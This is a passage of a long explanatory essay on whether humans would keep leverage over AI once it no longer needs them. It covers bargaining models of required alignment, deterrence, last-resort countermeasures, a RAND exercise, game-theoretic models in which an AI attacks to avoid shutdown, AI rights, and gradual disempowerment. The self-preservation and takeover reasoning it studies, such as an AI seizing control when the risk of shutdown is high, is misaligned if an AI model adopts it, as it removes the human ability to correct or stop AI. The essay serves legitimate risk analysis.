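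People might be saved if their needs shrank quickly enough. If the same progress raised s from 5 to 15, they would need only a fifteenth of the resources, about 0.07, and a γ of 0.1 would still protect them. The outcome depends on whether the AI's output outgrows both the harm people can do and their ability to live well on less.

In the model, nuclear deterrence is a case where θ is close to 1 and γ is very large. The superpowers hardly needed each other, but each could destroy most of what the other had. Growing richer did not protect either of them, because a hydrogen bomb destroys more wealth in a rich city than in a poor one. Humans would need some way of hurting AI that likewise does more damage as AI grows richer.

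Mohseni does not count a relationship as mutualistic if it rests only on the power to do damage, because the AI in such a relationship would do better if humans did not exist.

### How much an AI would have to care

If people have no leverage at all, only the AI's alignment can keep them as well off as before. Theorem 3 gives the amount of alignment required when θ is 1 and humans can't damage the AI. Under any bargaining rule, α has to be at least

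κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)

where b_H is the pre-AI payoff of 0.63. The formula compares what the AI gives up with what humans gain. With a capability of 100, leaving people a fifth of the resources costs the AI 20 units of output and gives them a payoff of 0.63. To think this worthwhile, the AI has to put about 97% of its weight on human welfare.

If the AI also has all the bargaining power, the exact requirement is κ / (κ + u_H′(x_h)), where u_H′(x_h) is how much humans would gain from a little more than the share they need. This is higher, because the AI chooses how much to leave them and stops as soon as a little more isn't worth it. With s at 5, the two formulas give:

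| AI capability (κ) | Minimum α under any bargaining rule | α needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

The numbers depend on the units we use for the two payoffs, so an α of 0.98 does not correspond to anything we could measure in a real AI. The trend is more meaningful because the requirement approaches 1 in any units.

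By Theorem 4, if the AI becomes more independent, gains bargaining power, or could hurt humans more in a breakdown, the share humans get never rises, so they never need less alignment. Each change either reduces what the AI loses by offering humans less or makes it harder for them to refuse.

### Can an AI have enough?

The rising requirement in the table depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from a little more land or energy grows without limit compared with what the same resources are worth to humans. An AI that wanted one well-run greenhouse would not fit the premise, but one that wanted as many greenhouses as possible might.

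Mohseni reran his calculations for an AI without insatiable goals, meaning that its goals do not become more valuable to it as it grows more capable. In cases where θ, δ and p were all high, which left people in a very weak position, the median alignment requirement fell from 0.98 to 0.51, and no case needed near-perfect alignment. So even if an AI's goals are not insatiable, people with no leverage generally need it to care about them somewhat.

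*Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives reasons to expect that an AI's goals would be insatiable. An AI is likely to want many things, and if even one of them has no natural limit, it will always have a use for more resources. Even a simple goal may have no limit in practice. An AI that wanted only to paint one car red could keep spending resources on making sure the car was red and on defending it against anyone who might paint it blue.

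This argument assumes that the AI will chase very small gains however little they matter to it. People mostly don't, and developers might be able to train AI not to. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AI systems so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. In one example, an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing control of the universe, and that there is a 51% chance humans will keep a promise to pay it if it cooperates. If it valued resources in proportion to their amount, it would cooperate only if promised most of the universe. With one kind of risk aversion, it would cooperate for about $394.

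In early experiments, language models that learned risk aversion from small gambles largely but not fully kept it when the gambles were astronomically large. Nobody can safely test whether it would hold when an AI has a real opportunity to take over. The proposal also stops working if an AI is almost certain it would win, because it would then be taking hardly any risk. An AI that no longer needs people and has little to fear from them could be in that position.

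Some goals may also be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control, gives the example of an AI that wants high scores from a grader, which its developers could simply provide. The article argues for satisfying such desires, but it also says that if 90% of an AI's desires were easy to satisfy and 10% were ambitious, satisfying the easy ones would leave the ambitious ones driving its behavior. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's point that one unlimited goal is enough.

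Another objection to the premise is that economic growth could let people live on an ever smaller share of resources. If s rises as fast as the AI's capability, the required alignment stays at 0.35 whether κ is 1 or 1,000. Mohseni accepts this, but replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce those needs only so far. He adds that growth gives an AI with no concern for humans no reason to leave them even a small share.

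### Does independence have to rise?

Mohseni assumes that the AI's independence, θ, rises with its capability. He gives reasons for this assumption, such as robots taking over the supply chain for computing, but does not derive it from the model. If θ stopped rising at 0.6, people could withhold 40% of the AI's output indefinitely.

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes a more hopeful relationship, in which humans and AI develop and specialise together under governance. In Mohseni's model, specialisation would help if people did work that AI could not do nearly as well alone. If AI left some jobs to people only because it was more useful elsewhere, θ could still be very close to 1.

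### More than two parties

In the main results, Mohseni also treats all AI systems as one party and all humans as another. Several AIs might instead compete for human workers, which would push up the human share. But no AI would bid more than the help was worth to it, so at a θ of 0.9 the bidding would stop at 10% of the resources. Copies of the same model might not compete at all.

When there are many AIs, those that leave resources to humans have less to grow with than those that keep everything. Suppose aligned AIs leave humans 20% of their resources, while monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs (those with goals their developers did not intend) and take 30% of the resources of each one they catch. Misaligned AIs then lose 15% on average, so they grow faster than aligned ones and gradually take over. The monitors would have to take at least 40% to prevent this.

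AI may not be a party with goals of its own. Eric Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* (2026) that people picture powerful AI as a single creature with its own goals because every intelligent thing they have met was an animal. If AI remains a tool, then the other party in Mohseni's model is whoever controls it, and α is how much the people in control care about everyone else. The rest of humanity could lose its leverage over them in the same way.

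Humans don't all have the same leverage either. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of people control the chips and other inputs that AI depends on. They remain as well off as before until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about them. Everyone else needs an α of 0.81 to remain as well off when θ is only 0.5. This gap comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and would suffer more in a breakdown, which seems likely but is not certain. An average could therefore hide that most people had become worse off.

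### Would an AI that needs nothing from us leave us alone?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) for giving some AIs legal rights. In the discussion below the post, he says he thinks humans would be fairly safe once they had little economic role. AIs could harm them more easily but would have less reason to. Hunter-gatherers today almost never stand in the way of anyone's plans, so hardly anyone has a reason to fight them. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies might have a reason to.

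He considers the reply that humans kill many wild animals without hostility, just by clearing land. He thinks people would do better than animals because they can negotiate agreements and might use technology to enhance themselves. AIs might also adopt norms against harming weaker agents, since each AI could one day be weaker than its successors.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered that norms work among humans because almost everyone cares about following them, and that there is no reason to assume AIs would. If AIs didn't care about people, they could all gain by agreeing to take what people own. Humans could offer concessions to avoid a fight, but the terms would get worse as humans grew weaker. Byrnes imagined a final offer that would let people die painlessly if they did not resist. Barnett replied that even extortion would not leave humans worse off than if AI had never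 existed, because AI would create so much new wealth. He admitted that he had not fully defended this claim.

Mohseni's model clarifies the disagreement with Barnett. If an AI could get everything it wanted without touching anything humans have, δ would be 0, and people would keep their old standard of living even if bargaining failed. Mohseni agrees with Barnett about this case. But people are not guaranteed a share of new wealth, and if the AI wants the land and energy they use, their disagreement payoff (what they get if bargaining fails) can fall below what they had before.

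I find Barnett's hunter-gatherer comparison less reassuring than he does.

Being unimportant protects people only if they hold nothing that a stronger party wants. *Can the AI be satisfied* gives the example of chimpanzees. Few people wish them harm and many try to protect them, but they are endangered because people want land and wood. Humans would also be harder to ignore than chimpanzees, since they could build a rival AI.

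Barnett's argument also leaves out people's wish to be able to correct AI, which may matter to them as much as wealth. Mohseni works out a case where no amount of wealth would make up for losing that ability completely, the AI has all the bargaining power, and its goals are limited. Humans can then be as well off as before only if

α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c)

Here c is the weight people put on control, g is how well the AI is achieving its own goals, and ρ is the chance that people with full control would use it to correct the AI. If c is 0.5 and g is 1, the AI needs an α of at least 0.29 when ρ is 0.2, and 0.62 when ρ is 0.8. The more likely people are to correct the AI, the more it has to care about them to allow it. So even an AI with modest goals might have reason to take control away from people while leaving them comfortable.

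### Losing leverage, welfare or life

Humans could lose all their leverage and still live well, depending on how much the AI takes from them. Suppose the AI no longer depends on people (θ = 1), they cannot damage it, and it does not care about them. They have nothing to bargain with, so they get their disagreement payoff, which depends on δ, the share of their old payoff that the AI takes. If δ is 0, they live as well as they did before AI. If δ is 0.5, they lose half their old payoff, and if δ is 1, they lose all of it.

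People could also become richer and still lose their say in what happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and government. Voting and consumer choice would then have less influence over how those systems work.

Extinction is less likely than disempowerment. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates about a 25% chance that everyone would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. If humanity survived, he would still expect around 35% of people to die, for an overall expected toll of about half of everyone alive. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

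Greenblatt thinks extinction is far from certain because keeping people alive would take so little. It would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and even preserving the Earth would probably use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI that cared about humans only slightly might accept that, unless it was very impatient or racing other AIs. He puts the chance that AIs would have at least this slight motivation at perhaps 85%. One reader of the notes put it at no more than 10 to 15%.

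This differs from Mohseni's finding that AI might need to be almost perfectly aligned because the two rest on different assumptions about how much humans need. Suppose preserving the Earth would keep people as well off as before and takes a billionth of all resources. In Mohseni's model, an AI with a capability of 1,000 and all the bargaining power would need an α of only about three millionths. If its capability were a billion, it would need an α of 0.73. Slight care is enough only if the share of resources humans need shrinks much faster than the AI's use for resources grows.

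Greenblatt's estimates are conditional on a successful AI takeover, so they don't estimate what happens when AI stops needing people. AI could reach that point without a takeover or after one.

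## Could deterrence, trade or law protect humans once AI no longer needs them?

Once people can no longer influence AI by withholding something it needs, they could still threaten it, trade with it, or try to live with it under a shared law. Countries and individuals who don't need each other already use deterrence, trade and law to keep the peace.

### What a threat would need

To deter self-sufficient AI as the superpowers deterred each other, people would need:

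- a way to retaliate that still works after the AI has struck first;
- an AI that knows about it and believes people would use it;
- a target whose loss would cost the AI more than it could gain by attacking.

Missile submarines are probably the deterrent most likely to survive a first strike, but an AI that had broken into military communications might block orders to their crews or send false ones.

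Making the AI believe the threat would be harder. A Cold War government could announce that it had submarines without revealing where they were, but people who threatened to use a secret flaw in the AI's software would have to prove that the flaw existed, and the proof might help the AI fix it. The AI might also doubt that people would carry out a threat that hurt them too. If they cut off the electricity, for example, most people could not survive for long without the water pumps, hospitals and food supply that depend on it.

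Self-sufficient AI would at least have a lot to lose, because it would own mines, chip factories and power stations, which are expensive and hard to hide. At first, a few hundred sites might hold most of its computers, so for a while it could be as vulnerable as the Soviet Union was. But it could spread out, store copies of itself in many places and bury whatever mattered most. As Mohseni's γ implies, the damage people could do would also have to grow as fast as the AI did to keep deterring it.

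### Last resorts against a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) looks for weapons that the United States could use alone, quickly and worldwide against an AI that had escaped human control and threatened people on a vast scale. It excludes attempts to deter or persuade the AI, but its findings still matter for deterrence because the strength of a threat depends on how well the threatened weapon would work.

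| Option | How feasible | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, which damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | Very uncertain, and probably over 100 explosions for a global effect | Widespread loss of power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Shutting down the internet | Very difficult, and likely to be incomplete | Severe disruption to finance, public safety, industry and the armed forces |
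| Specialised AI that attacks the rogue AI | More promising than the others, but speculative | Less direct damage, but people might lose control of it too |

Vermeer roughly estimates that strongly affecting a tenth of the world's land would take 150 nuclear explosions. Ordinary buildings weaken the electromagnetic pulse, and data centres may be especially well shielded, so nobody could know whether the attack would work without trying it. Other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. Even if the attack damaged the AI, shielded robots and backups might let it recover, and people would have crippled the computers and power grids they needed to fight it.

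The internet has few central points of failure, and many of the companies that would have to help shut it down are outside the United States. A clever AI might also find routes that people don't use. A shutdown would at best stop the AI from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to remove it from every machine it had already reached, and organise this without the internet.

Vermeer considers two kinds of specialised AI for fighting a rogue AI. One would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed, while the other would hunt the rogue AI down and delete it. People could give the hunter whole data centres to run on, whereas the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. But a hunter independent enough to win might be impossible to control, and strict limits might cause it to lose.

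Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together in advance and, above all, prevent the situation from arising. He did not assess local measures, such as cutting power to one group of data centres, but thinks they would probably be better where people know which sites to target. He also left out direct strikes on power and computing sites because they seemed hard to carry out worldwide. People might therefore have a usable threat against an AI that was still concentrated in a few places. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. To prepare for the impossible cases, he recommends investing now in systems that give an AI less to attack.

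### How officials responded in an exercise

RAND has also studied what people might do in such a crisis. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same two-hour exercise four times, beginning in spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US government officials and the rest analysts, played the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

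They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading around the world and taking over factories. The AI did not communicate, and nobody knew what its goals were.

The participants' plans depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work closely with China to lock down networks. They could hardly do both. An AI that expected people to blame one another would have less reason to fear retaliation.

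In every run, participants wanted to counterattack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but did not know which ones or whether the government could do it. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so far.

Participants asked for ways to deter other countries from taking advantage of the chaos. To deal with the AI itself, they asked for weapons and a better understanding of its motives and psychology. It is hard to threaten an opponent that doesn't answer and whose goals are unknown.

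The researchers wrote the scenario so that the AI had already spread, which made a pessimistic response more likely. Better preparation might have changed the participants' views, and Smith and colleagues plan to test this by giving future groups more tools and ready-made plans.

### When a threat provokes an attack

An effective threat can also be dangerous because it gives an AI a reason to attack the people who pose it. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) complained that writers on AI risk had neglected the possibility that an AI would try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat to its existence.

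Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a simple model of this choice. An AI earns one unit of reward in each period that it keeps running. In each period there is a probability q that people shut it down for good. The AI cares about the next period β times as much as the current one. If it always cooperates, its expected total reward is

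1 / (1 − β(1 − q))

It could instead seize control at a one-off cost of C. It would then earn nothing in that period, but people could never shut it down again. Its total would be

β / (1 − β) − C

Suppose β is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1% per period. Cooperating is worth about 50 units and taking over is worth 99 minus C, so the AI will attack if this costs it less than about 49 units. With the same β, other shutdown risks give:

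| Chance of shutdown per period | Most the AI would pay to take over |
|---|---|
| 0 | would not attack even for free |
| 0.1% | 8 units |
| 1% | 49 units |
| 5% | 82 units |

The more likely people are to switch the AI off, the more it gains by stopping them. A threat to punish the AI only if it attacks has the opposite effect, because it raises C. To deter an AI, people therefore have to convince it that they will leave it running as long as it behaves. This is difficult if they also want to switch it off whenever they find a fault or build a better model.

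Saklakov then gives people a choice as well. They can trust the AI or try to shut it down first, while the AI can cooperate or fight:

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | both do well | the AI takes over, which is a catastrophe for people |
| **People strike first** | people lose the AI's benefits, and the AI gets nothing | both suffer heavily |

Trust and cooperation can last if the AI would lose by taking over, because neither side gains by abandoning them. If the AI would gain or break even, people who know this will attack first, and an AI that expects an attack has no reason to cooperate. Peace can fail even when the AI does not want to fight, because people may wrongly suspect that it does.

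The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which may make attacking look better than it is. Suppose instead that a failed attempt ends in a permanent shutdown. With β at 0.99, a 1% shutdown risk and no other losses, the AI would need at least a 51% chance of winning before it attacked. Good defences could therefore deter an AI that wanted to take over. They would do much less to deter a self-sufficient AI that was almost certain to win. But if people had little chance of shutting that AI down, it would also have less reason to attack them in self-defence.

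### Why the two sides might not reach a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose people and an AI each have a 50% chance of winning everything, and a war would destroy 20% of it. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so any split that gives both of them more than 40% is better for both than war.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, uses this model to explain why humans and AI might fight anyway. His first worry is that the two sides will disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects to get 56% of what is at stake by fighting, and no split can give both of them that much. Such mistakes are likely because nobody can turn an AI's test score into its chance of winning a war, and humans and AI have never fought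 a war we could learn from. Both sides might also bluff, and some people might assume that an AI could never fight back.

His other main worry is that a deal might not last. Suppose people have a 90% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance later, and the two periods matter equally. If they fight now, they can expect 72% of the original resources in each period, or 144 points in total. If they wait, the AI could offer them everything for now. But later it would expect 72% from fighting, so it would leave them at most 28%. That adds up to at most 128 points, so they do better by fighting now. Both sides would prefer a deal in which the AI gave people a larger share later, but nobody could make the AI keep it.

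Goldstein compares this with Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, which was meant to stop Iraq from becoming more powerful. He thinks sudden jumps in AI's abilities would be especially dangerous, because gradual change gives the two sides more chance to renegotiate. An off switch would also be hard to agree on, because an AI that accepted one would immediately become weaker and might then have to accept worse terms on everything else.

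A war with AI might be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities or stop at a coastline because both sides recognise these as natural limits. An AI might have no cities, civilians or territory, so Goldstein suggests giving it territory. He also proposes measuring AI's abilities better, limiting how fast they grow and letting AI take part in democratic politics.

He restricts his argument to AI that is roughly as powerful as humans. He thinks these models would not apply to a vastly stronger AI, just as they don't apply to a person stepping on an anthill. The danger of a war that both sides have reason to fear may therefore be greatest before AI's advantage is overwhelming.

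### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Trade might give an AI a reason to keep people around even if it were better than them at everything. Suppose that in one hour an AI can do $10,000 worth of drug research or process 100 insurance claims, while a person can do $1 worth of research or process 10 claims. Each claim the AI processes costs it $100 in lost research, while each claim the person processes costs only 10 cents. The AI would therefore gain by paying the person up to $100 a claim, or $1,000 an hour.

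Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in processing claims, which means the person gives up less than the AI does to process each one. Mohseni reports that the economics writer Noah Smith uses this idea to argue that most people might keep well-paid jobs, because the supply of AI is limited. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, add that people might remain better than AI at some valuable tasks for a while. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects people to keep an advantage because people care about other people.

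The high wage depends on the AI's time being scarce. If anyone can build another machine that processes 10 claims an hour for 50 cents, nobody will pay a person more than 50 cents for the same work. The person would earn at most $5 in a ten-hour day. If food and housing cost $10 a day, they could not live on that, even with the same comparative advantage as before.

Economists whom Mohseni cites expect that once AI can do every job, wages will fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work. The cost of living could rise at the same time if developers of data centres and solar farms outbid farmers for land. Smith accepts an exception to his argument. If people can turn energy into more computing, it might be profitable to let humans starve and use the energy for AI.

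If chips, electricity or robots stayed scarce, people might still earn good wages for many years after AI became more capable than them.

Trade would protect humans only if the AI lost more by ending it than it gained by taking what they owned. Suppose trading with people adds 1% to an AI's output, while seizing their land and power stations would add 5%. The AI would do better to seize the property, unless people could inflict losses that outweighed the gain.

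### Rights for AI

Goldstein and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, think the law could make trade a better protection. Today, AI systems belong to the companies that make them. If an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI cannot pursue its goals if its owner switches it off or reprograms it, so it has a reason to resist. Its resistance gives the government a reason to shut it down.

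Salib and Goldstein argue that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. The following payoffs, with people's first, give an example:

| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People stay peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

People could threaten to punish AIs that misbehave, but an AI that already expects to be switched off has little more to fear. People could promise not to switch it off, but it might not trust them to keep the promise as it became more capable. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because the side that was destroyed could not sue.

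Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. An AI might then agree to develop a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Courts could enforce a deal of that size. Over time, billions of these deals could make peace worth far more than winning a conflict.

If trade added 5 to each side's payoff when both were peaceful, each would get 8 from peace and only 4 from attacking a peaceful partner, so neither would want to attack if it expected the other to stay peaceful. But a side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, because it would get 1 instead of 0. Trade would therefore give both sides a reason to keep the peace, but either might still strike first out of fear.

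Owning property could also make an AI easier to deter. A court could fine an AI that had money or take away its computing power, but one that owned nothing would have little to lose. Salib and Goldstein therefore think these rights must come before any serious system of legal duties for AI.

AIs could use their new rights to become more powerful, buying robots, mines and chip factories until they no longer needed human customers or had to obey human courts. Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously, but argue that where the rights have any effect, they should on balance make AIs less likely to harm people.

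They make an exception for the most capable AIs, which Mohseni quotes them as saying might need nothing from humans and might risk nothing by attacking humans. Self-sufficient AI could meet both conditions. The proposal is therefore much more promising during the dependence window than after it, unless the AIs still gained a lot from trade or had something to fear.

### Living on property instead of wages

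People might not need to sell anything if they could keep what they already owned. According to Mohseni, the economist Robin Hanson argues that it matters more for humans and AI to share a law that everyone accepts than to share values. If that law protected their property, people could live on the income from it, as retired people do.

People might live very well even if they owned only a small share of the economy. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger and people owned 1% of it, they would have ten times as much as the whole world produces today. AIs might also have reason to respect human property if they relied on the same law to trade with one another, because helping to confiscate people's savings might make their own less secure.

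Retired people have other protections, though. They can vote, they have children who care about them, and most workers expect to be old one day, whereas no AI expects to become human. A society can also take one group's property while its laws still protect everyone else. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The federal government expelled the Cherokee six years later anyway, and American courts kept enforcing other people's contracts.

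Many people also own very little, so they would need a share of the new wealth before their wages disappeared. Even people who owned a lot could lose it legally if AIs gained enough influence to change tax or property law.

Hanson's idea is more plausible if there are many AIs with different goals, none strong enough to ignore the rest. They would need a way to settle disputes, and might prefer to keep a legal system that already worked. A single dominant AI, or many copies with the same goals, would have much less use for courts.

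## When would lost leverage be impossible to recover?

People might still regain their influence later if threats, trade and law all failed to protect them. A country that loses a war can rebuild its army, and a union that loses a strike can call another. But some writers on AI think that people who lost their leverage over it would have no chance to regain it.

### Extinction, disempowerment and setbacks

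People use the word "irreversible" for very different outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate several of them:

- Extinction means that no living human remains, and nothing reverses it.
- Permanent disempowerment means that people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have lost both their influence over civilisation's future and every realistic way of getting it back.
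- A recoverable setback may kill many people or take decades to repair, but the survivors can repair it.

They add a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors could never rebuild.

The outcome that does the most harm at first may not be the permanent one. Suppose an AI locks engineers out of a country's power grid for a year. Thousands of people die, but this is a setback because the engineers eventually get back in. In another country, AI runs everything smoothly and nobody dies, but people are permanently disempowered because no vote, strike or lawsuit can ever again change what the AI does.

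Official definitions of "loss of control" disagree on whether people could regain it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found that the International AI Safety Report describes a loss with no clear way to regain control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open the possibility of recovery. They propose calling a loss "bounded" if people could contain it, even with great difficulty, and "strict" if it is permanent and as severe as extinction. They leave out disempowerment because it is too uncertain. This omits the hardest case, because disempowerment, unlike extinction, is not obviously permanent.

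It also matters who has lost control, and of what. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people who no longer understood how AI ran their farms would still control their food supply if they reliably got the food they wanted. One group could also keep control while another lost it.

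Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failing to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Suppose disempowered people have a 1% chance of regaining their influence in any given year. They then have a 63% chance of doing so within a century and a 99% chance within five centuries. Now suppose the chance starts at 1% but halves every ten years, because the AI keeps getting stronger and people forget how things work. The chance that they ever recover is then only about 14%. So anyone who calls a loss permanent has to explain why the chance of recovery would keep shrinking.

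### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that people should plan around the point of no return, when they can no longer do much to reduce the risk of AI takeover. People often try to predict the takeover itself instead, but the point of no return could come years before any AI is visibly in charge. He wrote partly for people choosing careers, because a plan that takes ten years to produce results is useless if the point of no return is five years away.

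He gives three examples. In one, a company has safely contained a superhuman AI but doesn't know how to align it, and rivals who can't be persuaded of the danger are about to build and release their own. Their AI might take years to conquer the world, but nobody could stop it except with another unaligned AI.

In another scenario, many weaker AIs have spread through the economy and are improving faster than safety research. They make so much money that political opposition prevents any slowdown. People then wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

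His last example needs only an AI that is very good at persuasion. Public debate becomes so tribal that governments and AI companies can no longer take the risk seriously, whatever the evidence.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kokotajlo quotes, applies the same reasoning to climate change, whose worst effects may arrive long after the last chance to prevent them.

### How the date moves

A reader of Kokotajlo's post objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible actions. The reader gave the example of a falling ball, which speeds up by 9.8 metres per second every second. A net that can stop the ball at up to 9.8 metres per second works only during the first second, while one that can stop it at twice that speed works for two seconds. When it becomes too late to catch the ball therefore depends on which nets we have.

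The same is true of AI. Suppose an action takes l years to carry out and stops working in year e. People have to begin it by year e − l. The point of no return is the latest such date among all the actions available to them:

T = max(e − l)

Here is an invented example in which AI becomes self-sufficient in 2040:

| Action | Time needed | Stops working | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a movement that gets a law passed | 8 years | 2036 | 2028 |
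| Negotiate a treaty limiting chip production | 5 years | 2037 | 2032 |
| Prepare to cut power to the main data centres | 1 year | 2039 | 2038 |

For campaigners who can only build a movement, the point of no return is 2028. For a government that can also negotiate a treaty, it is 2032, and for a group of governments that can do both and take a third action, it is 2038. Adding an action can postpone the date or leave it unchanged. However, a new action helps only if somebody could carry it out, and it is easy to include actions that nobody could take.

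The reader also doubted that there would be any single date, because influence declines gradually. The treaty in the table, for example, might have a 60% chance of working if negotiations began in 2028, 40% in 2030 and 10% in 2032. Someone who thinks the treaty is worth trying only if it has at least a 40% chance would put its deadline in 2030.

Kokotajlo's post had allowed for a gradual loss, and he replied that he had always meant a point of no return for a particular group, measured against the influence that group has now. The two hardly disagree about the facts. The date of that point is useful to someone who has listed their options, but misleading as a forecast for humanity as a whole.

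Kokotajlo still sees options. In July 2026, he and five co-authors proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. They don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, so they seem to believe it is already too late for that.

Some actions stop being available because nobody is willing to take them. *ai timelines and points of no return* defines a "soft" point of no return, after which people could still turn powerful AI systems off but there is too little geopolitical will left to do it. One critic replied that political will comes and goes. GPT-4o is a small example. OpenAI withdrew the model in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days because so many people missed it, and retired it from ChatGPT the following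 year. Lost will is permanent only if something prevents it from returning, for instance if every institution that could order a shutdown has come to depend on the AI.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason why lost leverage might not return. Institutions have served people partly out of need. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even selfish rulers gain by keeping the population healthy, educated and fairly content. Companies need workers and customers. If AI takes over these roles, the people who run institutions have less reason to care what everybody else wants.

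They compare this with rentier states, which get their income from natural resources such as oil instead of taxing their citizens, and are often less accountable to those citizens. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from wage taxes. Better schools partly pay for themselves, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. If 95% of the revenue comes from AI companies instead, the same schools add little revenue to offset their cost.

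The changes can reinforce one another. Companies that have grown rich from AI can pay for lobbying and media that help win looser rules, and looser rules let them automate more. People in general could lose their influence this way even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

This also weakens the incentive to reverse the process. Nineteenth-century factory owners needed workers, so a strike could force them to negotiate. If institutions no longer need people, protests do them little harm. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could be effectively irreversible.

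Institutions can stay responsive to people for reasons other than needing them. Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil. But Norway still relies on Norwegians to staff its police, army and courts. No state has yet been able to do without people in all of these roles at once, so we can't learn from Norway or the less democratic oil states what would happen if one could.

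In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection. In gradual scenarios, feedback always makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people notice what is happening to them and organise. They may even react before it happens, as depositors do when they empty a bank because of a rumour that it will fail. Jedlička therefore expects the prospect of powerful AI to cause serious social conflict, which could slow, redirect or reverse the trend.

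I think this is a good reason to doubt that people would lose leverage smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect them to recover it afterwards. A general strike is most powerful while employers still need the strikers. Conflict could also speed up the loss, because a government that fears mutiny has more reason to replace its soldiers with machines.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could measure how much influence people still have, require humans to make certain decisions, limit what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to support people. They also suggest strengthening democracy and giving people AI representatives that argue for their interests. Restrictions on AI are mostly stopgaps, because the cost of keeping people in roles that AI performs better rises as AI improves. A country that drops the restrictions also gains an advantage over those that keep them.

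### Cutting off machines that still have human-run parts

People who have lost most of their influence might still run something that AI needs. If they operate the last factory that makes a chemical vital to making chips, they can close it.

The closure can work only if the AI's stocks run out before it can replace the workers. If it has enough of the chemical for 18 months and needs three years to build its own factory, the closure will eventually hurt it. If it needs only a year, the closure will just prompt it to build the factory. The workers also have to know that their factory matters, and enough of them have to refuse to work for long enough, even under threat.

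A successful shutdown may give people only a temporary advantage. The designs for the robots and the AI would still exist, and somebody could use them to rebuild both. To regain their leverage for good, people would have to control what anyone built next. They would need inspectors, laws and international agreements that had survived the shutdown.

This route closes gradually as the number of human-run parts falls, and disappears once AI has replaced the last of them.

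### Making AI need people again

People could instead try to make AI depend on them again. This would require some necessary job that people could do and that AI could not do without them.

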